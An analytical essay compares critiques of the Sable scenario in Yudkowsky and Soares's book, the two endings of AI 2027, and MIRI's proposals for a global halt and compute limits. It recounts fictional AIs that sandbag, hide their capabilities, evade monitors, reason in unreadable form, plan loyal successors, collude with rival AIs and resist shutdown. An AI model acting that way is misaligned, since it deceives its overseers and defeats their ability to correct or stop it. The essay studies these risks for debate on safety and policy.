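The journalist Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and has argued with Yudkowsky about the rest for years. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she finds three premises that the book defends at length and two more that it relies on but hardly defends. Here they are with her verdicts and what the Sable story adds to each:

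| Premise | Piper's verdict | What the story adds |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to | Right, if it has long-term goals | One way it could happen |
| It would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect | Uncertain before reading the book and uncertain after | Nothing, because Sable has such goals from the start |
| All existing plans to prevent this will fail | Current methods aren't enough, but the case against learning more is unproven | One company's plan fails, because the writers decided it would |
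| Nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals | Barely argued, though most of the serious disagreement is here | Nothing, because Sable has long-term goals |
| It makes no sense to wait for more warning signs | Not proven | A case in which waiting would be fatal |

The premise about long-term goals is easy to overlook. Piper thinks most people who aren't worried imagine a much better ChatGPT that answers questions brilliantly and has no plans of its own, not a hostile superintelligence that they could outwit. A story that starts with a scheming AI won't persuade them, since they doubt anyone will build one. Piper answers that companies are trying to build AI employees that can act independently, though they may not succeed.

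She finds the premise about power convincing because of her own experience with her children. They are astonished when she works out who spilled the superglue, even though it is all over the five-year-old's hands. Young children don't know what gives them away, so they can't make a plan that would fool an adult. She expects adults to do about as well against a superintelligence.

Kraus organises his review around three questions that he considers unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anybody builds superhuman AI. The story is mainly about the second question, and it assumes that alignment is hard. "Not much" happens in it before superhuman AI is built, which Kraus thinks is its least realistic feature.

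### The reply

A defender of the book can say that Part I argues for the premise and Part II answers a different question, how a misaligned AI could win. Many people say they can't see how a computer program could kill anyone, and a concrete story answers them directly. Without the story in chapters seven to nine, the book would still have the comparison with evolution, the point about unreadable numbers and the Mink examples, because none of them depends on anything Sable does. The argument therefore doesn't use the story as a premise, so the book as a whole isn't circular.

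The argument for misalignment therefore has to stand without Sable, and several careful readers think it doesn't justify a claim as strong as the book's title. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and change course. Collier adds that today's leading systems learn from human writing, which might give them values closer to human ones than the book predicts. Both points are reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would almost certainly be misaligned, though neither shows that it would be aligned.

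Part III argues that developers won't solve the problem in time by comparing it with three kinds of engineering. Some faults in a space probe appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can speed up faster than its operators can respond. And computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker, which here could be the AI itself. Kraus accepts that such comparisons are informative but doesn't think they settle the matter. He suggests, for example, that developers might use weaker AI systems to help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to help and still safe enough to use.

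In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms defends the book against Collier but concedes that it fails to show that building a superintelligence would certainly kill us. He also refuses to defend the thesis by limiting it to the alignment techniques of 2025, because developers will know more by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, and what matters is whether they will know enough. Collier says she would agree with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies, which puts her view much closer to Harms's than either is to the book's title.

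The story can't justify the confident claim in the title either. Readers who all agreed that a misaligned superintelligence would win could still disagree about how likely misalignment is. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the risk at around 95–99%, while his own estimate is below 25%. The quality of the Sable story can't account for a gap that large.

Harms's defence also has a circular step. He says that the "It" in the title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier answers that such a system could do so by definition, but she doubts that every misaligned superintelligence could. Harms's definition makes the title close to a truism, but doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build "It". The book's own thesis, about any superintelligence built with anything like current methods, is a much bolder claim, and the definition doesn't help to prove it.

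### Does the story need a sudden jump?

Collier and Harms disagree most about how quickly AI would improve. Yudkowsky used to emphasise an intelligence explosion, in which an AI becomes better and better at improving itself and soon far surpasses humans. Collier notes that only two sentences of the book's introduction discuss such rapid progress, yet she thinks the book's conclusions depend on it. She believes that if AI improves gradually, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

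Harms replies that Yudkowsky and Soares limited Sable's self-improvement on purpose, to show that their core argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Sable could try to make itself much smarter early on, but it holds back because it isn't sure that the result would share its goals. It becomes a true superintelligence only after humans have lost control.

This is a good use of a story. If someone claims that AI can't take over without an intelligence explosion, a coherent story in which it does is a counterexample. The video makers also removed an assumption to see whether the plot still worked, which can show which assumptions the writers could do without.

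But AI could improve suddenly without an intelligence explosion. Collier points to the overnight run, when "a new sort of mind begins to think" with abilities that earlier models lacked. One commenter replied that Sable combines three engineering advances, about as many as separated GPT-5 from GPT-4. He thought reality would probably be somewhat smoother, but didn't see Sable as magic. Another commenter, who also sympathised with the book, accepted that Sable's abilities jump and that the jump breaks Galvanic's monitoring. This evidence suggests that the story relies on a fairly abrupt jump, though not on an intelligence explosion.

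The jump matters because it determines how much Galvanic could have learned beforehand. If Sable is a stronger version of models that had already tried to cheat and escape, Galvanic could have studied those attempts. If it is something quite new, Galvanic had little warning, but the writers need to explain why we should expect something quite new. Collier accuses them of trying to claim both. Harms thinks there would be only one chance with or without a jump. He compares it to deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers already have a lot of relevant knowledge about spacecraft, but if their one attempt fails, everyone dies. He is right that practice wouldn't provide a second attempt, but it could make the only attempt much more likely to succeed, which is enough for Collier to dispute the book's certainty.

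### The barriers between misalignment and extinction

A misaligned AI could be harmless if its owners limit what it can do, or if somebody stops it in time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list six barriers that might all have to fail before a misaligned AI causes extinction. They stress that each failure needs its own explanation and that the order can vary. In the Sable story the barriers fail like this:

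| Barrier | How it fails in the story | Explained or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment: the system respects its designers' aims | Sable acquires other aims | Assumed here, argued for in Part I |
| Evaluation: developers find out what the system can do | Sable hides its best results, and its thoughts no longer set off the monitor | Partly explained |
| Containment: the system can affect the world only through limited channels | Sable influences the public version, whose copies steal the full model | Partly explained |
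| Governance: companies and governments prevent unsafe use | There is no meaningful regulation, and hundreds of companies use Sable uncritically | Assumed |
| Intervention: people notice the danger and stop it | Investigators blame human hackers, and nobody connects the plague with AI | Assumed |
| Preservation or recovery: enough survives to rebuild | Sable keeps people alive until machines can replace them, then leaves no survivors | Explained, if Sable becomes a superintelligence |

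So the story is most informative about evaluation and containment, where Sable has to do something clever and the reader can judge whether it would work. Governance and intervention fail because the story makes the rest of the world passive. It would test these barriers better if a regulator demanded an inspection or an epidemiologist suspected an AI, and Sable had to deal with them.

The recovery barrier usually gets too little attention. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an enormous disaster needn't cause extinction, because people live in many places and some could adapt. Yudkowsky and Soares do explain why nobody survives in their story, but their explanation requires a self-sufficient machine economy. Collier reports that the biologists she spoke to doubted even the earlier step, the engineered disease, because it would take repeated experiments that nobody can rush. Without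 the disease or the machine economy, Sable could probably still do serious harm, but it couldn't cause extinction in the way the book describes.

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that. Suppose an AI is misaligned and each of the other five barriers has a 75% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five fail about 24% of the time. But suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the AI is clever enough to get past every barrier, and that otherwise each barrier independently has an even chance of holding. Each barrier still fails 75% of the time overall, but all five fail together about 52% of the time.

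Much of the dispute about the story is over which of these calculations is more realistic. Kraus identifies points in the plot where tighter security at Galvanic, better monitoring or safer biology laboratories might have stopped Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares think this misses the point, because a much smarter opponent would get past those obstacles too. Piper's five-year-olds face such an opponent. But at the start of the story Sable is only somewhat smarter than people, and it has no money, factories or legal authority. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that intelligence doesn't turn into power without such things. Extra barriers would probably help most at that stage, and the story provides little information about how a better-defended world would have fared.

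Several of those barriers would be useful even if the premise is false. If Sable had been perfectly aligned, a foreign intelligence service could still try to steal the model, and a terrorist could still try to misuse a badly guarded laboratory, so better security for both would be worth having. A system for reading Sable's thoughts would find no secret plan, but Galvanic would need to check to know that.

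## AI 2027: one decision, two endings

In the Sable story, nobody in authority learns that the AI is dangerous in time to stop it. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a committee of executives and officials learns that the world's most advanced AI may be working against its makers, and has to decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has one ending in which the committee carries on and everyone dies, and another in which it slows down and people stay in control.

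The AI, Agent-4, is misaligned in both endings, so we can't learn how likely misalignment is by comparing them. The comparison might show how much depends on the committee's decision, but the decision isn't the only difference, because in the better ending developers also solve alignment about three months after the vote.

### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain, the fictional American company, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026, Agent-1 helps it make algorithmic progress at 1.5 times the normal pace. The speedup rises to three times with Agent-2 in January 2027, ten times with Agent-3 by June, and about fifty times with Agent-4 in September. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. By autumn, China's leading company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain and has half as much computing power.

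AI 2027 explains Agent-4's misalignment much as Cotra explained Alex's. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, training rewards answers that only look honest just as it rewards honest ones. Agent-4 ends up wanting to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It plans to build a successor, Agent-5, that will serve Agent-4 instead of following OpenBrain's written rules. AI 2027 presents this as one specific guess and says that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have.

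The evidence against Agent-4 is suggestive but not conclusive. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and takeover, but these probes often give false alarms. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee to run the company jointly with its executives.

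The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. Others reply that nobody has proved it, and that a pause would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their minds would reverse the decision.

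### Decisions before and after the vote

The vote is the most dramatic decision point in *AI 2027*, but there are several earlier ones:

| Date in 2027 | Question | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| February | Should the government take over OpenBrain? | The president only adds security requirements, too late to prevent the theft of Agent-2 |
| March | Should Agent-3 reason in a form people can't read? | OpenBrain lets it, because it makes the system more capable |
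| April | What should follow from inconclusive alignment tests? | OpenBrain leaves doubters to prove their case and uses Agent-3 to help align the next system |
| July | Should the government slow OpenBrain down? | Rival companies ask for regulation, but the president backs OpenBrain |
| August | Should America negotiate limits on AI with China? | Chinese diplomats raise the idea and get nowhere |
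| September | Should OpenBrain stop using Agent-4? | The company's leaders keep it running |

The March decision to let the AIs stop reasoning in English may matter as much as the vote. Until then, researchers could read the AIs' reasoning. Agent-3 instead passes itself long lists of numbers, which carry far more information than words. AI 2027 says that if the systems doing AI research in 2027 still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its story will be too pessimistic. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain in effect reverses the March decision after the vote. If it had kept the AIs reasoning in English all along, it would have had much better evidence in September.

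The race ending also includes a chance to change course after the vote. In November, China's leader offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the president turns him down because America is winning. December is "probably the last month" in which people could plausibly have kept control, which leaves about two months after the vote. But AI 2027 also says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than the scenario describes. If the window changed in proportion, it could be less than two weeks or most of a year. Most of a year would give a government time to hold hearings and commission new tests, but with only two weeks it would have to rely on existing plans.

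### What the committee would need to know

Suppose a committee member thinks Agent-4 has a probability *m* of being misaligned. If it is, the member expects that continuing will lead to disaster, as it does in the race ending, and that slowing down has a chance *s* of preventing this. If Agent-4 is actually safe, slowing down still has a chance *h* of causing a disaster, perhaps because a reckless rival gets ahead. To avoid disaster, the member should vote to slow down if

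*m* × *s* > (1 − *m*) × *h*

If *m* is 30% and *h* is 10%, slowing down is better as long as *s* is more than about 23%. A member who puts *s* at 5% should vote to slow down only if they think misalignment is at least twice as likely as not. These figures are invented, and AI 2027 doesn't supply real ones. It does show why members who agree about the evidence against Agent-4 might still vote differently. They may disagree about what China would do, or about how much OpenBrain could achieve with the extra time.

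In the story, only the few people on the committee also get to decide. Congress, the public and America's allies are all alarmed by October, but none of them has a vote. Someone who wanted a different result could try to change who sits on the committee or get it better evidence beforehand. They could do either without knowing whether any future system will be misaligned.

### How the slowdown ending solves alignment

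After the vote to slow down, Kokotajlo and colleagues have OpenBrain solve its problem in four steps:

1. It locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Weaker AI systems read the messages and collect lies, which the company uses to train a lie detector.
2. It brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict each other. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret the inside of an AI system and has been hiding this. OpenBrain shuts it down.
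3. It builds Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 is also misaligned, and it speeds up research only twentyfold where Agent-4 managed seventyfold, but people can read its plans.
4. Researchers try one training method after another and read each new system's reasoning to see what the method has done. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

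In this ending, OpenBrain solves alignment before it builds a superintelligence, Safer-4, in April. So the version of the premise in which alignment isn't solved in time is false for OpenBrain here, though it is true in the race ending. The two endings share only the narrower assumption that Agent-4 is misaligned.

If alignment took three years instead of three months, the same vote could have a much worse outcome. In the scenario, DeepCent catches up by December even though OpenBrain makes fast progress on safety. After a year without an aligned system, the committee would face the same choice again, with China ahead. The better outcome therefore depends both on slowing down and on alignment being fairly easy once people try hard enough.

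It also depends on other assumptions. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%, compared with 10% for China's DeepCent. Because AIs now do all the research in both countries, this advantage gradually restores America's lead. The rival companies' leaders have to agree to the merger, and China, which considers going to war, has to decide against it. Some people in charge of OpenBrain fantasise about using its AI to take over the world, but none of them tries.

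Even in the story, the researchers aren't sure they have aligned Safer-4. AIs wrote most of the tests and arguments for its safety, and some staff beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. A footnote adds that OpenBrain used Agent-4 itself to help train Safer-1, trusting that it could keep Agent-4 under control. AI 2027 then makes Safer-4 aligned. DeepCent's misaligned superintelligence secretly bargains with Safer-4 for a share of the resources in space.

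One ending of AI 2027 is better than extinction, but a very small group of people controls the AIs. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### Is only the race ending realistic?

Max Harms takes only the race ending seriously. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which MIRI published as his personal view, he says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He calls it an exercise in hope, and thinks that is fine to write as long as readers recognize it as one.

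The *AI 2027* team wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They note that this was harder because they were aiming for a good outcome from a difficult situation. They say they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they think slowing down is better than racing.

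The slowdown ending resembles a reverse stress test because it starts from a required outcome, so its good result is not evidence that things would go well. It is useful because it shows what had to go right. If writers who knew the subject well needed cooperative rivals, a fivefold advantage in computing power and a quick solution to alignment, a committee considering the same plan should ask which of these it has.

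The race ending is more of a forecast than the other ending, but its details aren't necessarily likely. Harms finds it unrealistically smooth because wars, scandals and new laws interrupt real projects, and he thinks such events can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. The writers say that when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and their median estimates were somewhat later.

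Even if slowing down works only by a miracle, Harms opposes racing, because he wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks that people will probably be safe if they reach 2050 without a huge disaster or handing the planet over to AI, and that researchers can now do useful alignment work on existing systems. In his view, the *s* in the committee's calculation is tiny for a delay of a few months and much larger for a delay of a few decades. He therefore disagrees with the slowdown ending largely about how long alignment takes, which neither ending can settle.

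He also doubts some of the conditions that give the committee its power. He expects several American companies to be nearly tied, China to be level with them or ahead, and most of the public to care little about the leaked memo. In that world, if a committee at one company voted to slow down, the other companies would overtake it.

### A third ending

One of the scenario's writers later described, in an online comment, another ending that the team had tried to write, which was much closer to what they wanted. In it, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop when they find evidence of severe misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty to pause development of smarter-than-human AI and enforce it through controls on computing power. Researchers then work on alignment for one to twenty years, or longer if necessary. Meanwhile, governments try to make sure that no single group controls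 the technology, and a large part of humanity gets some say in what the final system should do. The team found it hard to make this ending feel realistic.

This ending requires two rival governments to keep an agreement for perhaps twenty years, rather than a quick solution to alignment. In the published story, China wants a mutual slowdown in both endings, which suggests that one of the governments might be willing. By December in the slowdown ending, the two countries have been working on ways to enforce an agreement. The talks fail because neither side wants to appear to give in and neither is convinced that the checks would catch the other cheating.

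The AI Futures Project treats failure to write a plausible story for a policy as a warning sign, and by that standard this attempt counts against the treaty. It may be weak evidence, though, because large political changes often look implausible until they happen. A reader replied that people would have laughed at a forecast that European countries would give up their colonies, or that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave. The team was also trying to arrange the treaty in the autumn of 2027, when the story left almost no time for one. It has since published a treaty scenario, AI 2040.

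### Do readers take it as advice to race?

The critic SE Gyges argues that readers take AI 2027 as advice to race. The writers reply on their website that they aim for accuracy, are not recommending anything, and are not trying to bring events about by predicting them. AI 2027 also includes an ending called "race", in which racing kills everyone.

That is a good defence of their intentions, but it doesn't show what readers conclude. The slowdown ending could easily encourage someone who already wanted to beat China. In it, America concentrates its computing power in one project, pauses briefly to make its AI safe, adopts a strategy of "We win, they lose", and comes out ahead. A reader who assumes that alignment takes three months could conclude that the country needs a lead of at least three months and should therefore go faster now, while someone who expects alignment to take twenty years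 would have no such reason to hurry. We would have to ask readers to find out how many conclude that America should speed up.

### Would defenders stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions an auxiliary premise of the race ending. He expects superintelligence later than 2027 but accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument. He objects that only the leading AI seems to benefit from this progress. In that ending, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 people are as easy to kill with a disease as they are today.

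In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 quietly spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin lists some defences that people are already developing. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would now infect about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

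The factor of 3 depends on detecting the infection, which a quiet weapon is designed to prevent. Without that factor, the reduction is only sixfold and each case still infects 2.5 people. Buterin therefore also wants sensors that can recognise unfamiliar viruses in the environment. He argues that a good chance of an attack partly failing might be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He doesn't claim that people would escape unharmed.

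He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder has a great advantage, but if everyone has one, developers can fix their software before releasing it. He admits that most cybersecurity experts are less optimistic. He suggests countering persuasion by giving people their own AI assistants that are loyal to them and can spot manipulation.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, asks who would make these loyal assistants. In the race ending, nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. Abram Demski, another commenter, makes the same point about all the defences. The best AIs belong to one coalition, and they can fail to develop any defence that would block their takeover, or develop a bad version of it.

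Tom Davidson thought people might notice, because OpenBrain could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences, ask human experts for fifty of their own, and look for good ideas the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted that this would persuade enough people. He said outside experts could already list safeguards against concentrated power that OpenAI hasn't adopted, but this wouldn't convince everyone that the company is evil. Lukas Finnveden replied that OpenBrain's staff would have far more influence over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if all the staff distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted it.

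The exchange shows that the race ending requires more than Agent-4 being misaligned. Every leading AI, including China's, must be misaligned, and they must cooperate with each other. If even one capable system were aligned, it could help build the filters and sensors, and Buterin's objection would be strong. If none were, he would have to explain how people could build them without reliable help from AI, or force an untrustworthy AI to build them properly.

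Even with an aligned AI on their side, the defenders might start too late. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lag behind the leader would be too long. Davidson thinks six months matters less, because an AI takeover would probably depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that slower progress would leave more room for defence. He also shares Buterin's worry about treating a single dominant, aligned AI as the only way forward, and would prefer international coordination.

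### Three companies instead of one

A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops the assumption that one company dominates. Two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. The change reflects the industry at the start of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead. AI 2027 had put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, and Harms seems to have been right when he called that gap "very wrong" in April 2025.

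Stronger competition makes the committee's vote less powerful. If OpenBrain spends three months on safety while two American rivals are one month behind, both will pass it before it has an aligned system. The government would have to slow all three companies. They might also resist a merger more than AI 2027's trailing companies did, because each would have a real chance of winning.

On the other hand, three companies have three chances to build an aligned AI. If each has a hypothetical 20% chance and the chances are independent, at least one succeeds about 49% of the time. But Demski points out that the companies may train similar systems on similar data, so they might all succeed or all fail together, which would leave the chance at 20%. Kokotajlo's test is also stricter, because he wants the most powerful AI to be aligned. Whichever company builds that AI, the chance that it is aligned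 is still 20%, because the other companies' successes don't count toward this test.

Several misaligned AIs could be better or worse for people than one. Finnveden expects them to join forces against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one might instead side with humans against its rivals in return for a larger share. A third replied that people could not make a superintelligence keep such an agreement.

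The 2026 scenario also changes a second assumption. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down without much trouble. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* doesn't assume that shutdown would be easy, and one commenter praises it for exploring Agent-4's resistance. Because the number of competitors and the ease of shutdown have both changed, a different outcome wouldn't show which change was responsible. Finding out would require two more stories: one with close competitors and an Agent-4 that people can switch off, and one with a single dominant company and an Agent-4 that resists.

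## MIRI's halt proposals: what a halt would require

In AI 2027's better ending, one company slows down and solves alignment in about three months. MIRI's Technical Governance Team thinks the work may take decades, and has set out what governments would have to do to get that much time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and recommend a worldwide halt. Six months later, they and two colleagues published a draft treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

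Neither paper tells a story, but both assume that developers won't solve alignment in time, and the team doesn't fully defend that assumption. Scher and colleagues open with the thesis of the book that contains the Sable story, then ask, "If that's the case, what should we do about it?" Someone who doubts the assumption can still check whether the treaty follows from it and which parts of the treaty would be worth having anyway.

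### The four trajectories

In Light-Touch, governments leave most decisions to the AI companies. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper describes this as similar to the situation in April 2026. In the US National Project, the American government takes charge of AI development, races to build superintelligence and uses it to gain power over every other country. In Threat of Sabotage, the great powers keep AI weak by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

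In Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development anywhere, and probably use them at some point. The off switch consists of laws, institutions and technology. A country could help build it without having decided that anyone should use it.

Barnett and Scher rate each trajectory for four kinds of catastrophe. One is lock-in, where the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

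| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their armed forces. Threat of Sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists out but open enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt them. Barnett and Scher list seven ways the US National Project could fail, and only one of them is misalignment. For instance, China might overtake the United States or threaten war to stop the project, or the project's leaders might seize power.

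The premise affects the loss-of-control column most. If we cross that column out, the halt still does at least as well as every alternative on each remaining risk. But the ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the table has no column for benefits. If alignment were solved, the other trajectories might bring new medicines and economic growth much sooner. We can't determine from grades of low, mid and high whether a smaller risk of war is worth delaying those benefits.

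MIRI also assumes that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because the winner's system would probably be misaligned whichever country built it. This expectation of misalignment makes a halt seem necessary and gives rivals a reason to agree to one. A government that doesn't share it has a reason to keep racing, since who gets there first would matter very much if alignment succeeded.

Barnett and Scher list their other assumptions in an appendix and say that their plans would change if these were substantially wrong. They assume that dangerous AI could arrive within years or decades, that AI would go from human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and that defensive technology will often fail to keep up with offensive technology. They also assume that enough countries could agree on a halt and enforce it.

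### Why the halt must be global

If nobody can align a superintelligence, one built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Scher and colleagues compare their proposed treaty with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear powers down but didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting the bomb. The world has survived those exceptions, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside their treaty would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. Members would therefore have to refrain from building one and also help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent non-members from doing so.

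Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years. They say nobody knows how long it would then take to get from the frontier to superintelligence.

If alignment took three months, as it does in AI 2027, six months would be plenty. An American pause might then be enough, and would be far easier to arrange than a global treaty. The need for a global halt therefore depends on how long alignment takes as well as on how dangerous a misaligned superintelligence would be.

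The halt would also have to begin early. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. Once somebody has trained a system that is dangerous just to run, governments have to control how people use computers as well as how they train new models. The draft treaty therefore forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, not only the last step.

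### The limits on training and chips

A treaty that bans superintelligence needs some way to recognise a forbidden project before it succeeds. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits on what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They use the amount of arithmetic instead, which inspectors can measure. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step such as one addition or multiplication. For chips, they use the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, as the standard of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives these limits and the reasons for them:

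| Limit | What the treaty would do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban larger training runs | Current methods probably can't produce dangerous AI below this level, and it leaves some margin for better methods |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban larger runs that retrain models from before the treaty | Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025, and people can freely download many of them |
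| 10^22 FLOP | Require approval and monitoring for larger runs | Smaller models have seemed harmless so far, and monitoring would reveal new methods |
| 16 H100s or equivalent | Require larger clusters to be in monitored sites | A banned run on a smaller cluster would be very slow |

The treaty's main limit is strict enough that it would have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, because training it took about 3×10^24 FLOP. Officials could make exceptions for uses they considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

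The limits on training and on chips complement each other. With optimistic but realistic settings, 16 H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need about two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with a small cluster could therefore train a modest model in a week without asking permission, but could hardly train a banned one. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

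The chips have to be in known places because inspectors can't yet tell from a distance what a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that report on their own use securely enough, so this requirement might lapse during the halt. They also want to find existing chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

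The premise explains why Scher and colleagues chose low limits, but none of these numbers follows from it alone. They say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. If developers could correct a misaligned superintelligence after building it, governments could start with generous limits and tighten them when something went wrong. A wide margin makes sense if the first mistake might be fatal.

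### Why a long halt needs limits on research

Even with a fixed limit on training, AI would keep improving, because researchers find ways to get more out of the same amount of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the training needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After *t* years, a run at the limit would achieve what used to take

10^24 × 3^*t* FLOP

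If a halt put no limits on research, a permitted training run two years later would be as effective as a run with 9 times as much compute at the start of the halt. After 20 years, it would be as effective as a run with about 3.5 billion times as much.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Grok-3, a leading model of early 2025, took 4.6×10^26 FLOP, 460 times the treaty's limit. At threefold progress a year, a permitted run would match Grok-3 after about 5.6 years. In December 2025 Epoch estimated that progress was closer to sixfold a year, which would shorten this to 3.4 years.

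Matching Grok-3 would not be a catastrophe, since people used Grok-3 without one. It shows how quickly a fixed limit would stop holding AI back. The time until somebody could build a superintelligence within the limit depends on how much training one would need, which nobody knows. The last three rows here use invented figures:

| Training needed with 2025 methods | Multiple of the limit | Years at threefold progress | Years at sixfold progress |
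|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6×10^26 FLOP (Grok-3) | 460 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 1 million | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| 10^33 FLOP | 1 billion | 18.9 | 11.6 |

Governments could respond by lowering the limits every year. To keep up with threefold progress a year, they would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty says that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would reach those computers after roughly 3.5 to 4.6 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

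A two-year halt probably wouldn't need a ban on research. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level by a factor of about 7. Even if researchers made another breakthrough of that size on top of two years of normal progress, a permitted training run would only match one that used about 65 times as much computation at the start of the halt, which is well short of Grok-3.

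Threefold annual progress may be unrealistic over 20 years. The trend comes from a period when companies had growing computing power for experiments, and a halt would take much of that power away. Barnett and Scher ask how much progress depends on such experiments, and note that new ideas may become harder to find. But the argument doesn't depend on the full 3.5 billion-fold gain. Even if progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a permitted run after 20 years would match one that used about 3,300 times as much computing power at the start of the halt.

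The case for a research ban depends on how long the halt must last, which depends on how hard Scher and colleagues assume alignment to be. Governments can probably do without the ban if alignment needs two years of work, but not if it needs twenty.

Scher and colleagues give two further reasons for limiting research. A breakthrough might come with little warning, and somebody might invent a kind of AI that needs far less computing power than today's. Either could happen in the first month of a halt, so both are reasons to restrict research even during a short halt, though weaker ones because there is less time for either to happen.

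The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also cover more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading one training run across many sites, which would make cheating easier. The treaty would explicitly allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they aren't happy to propose it.

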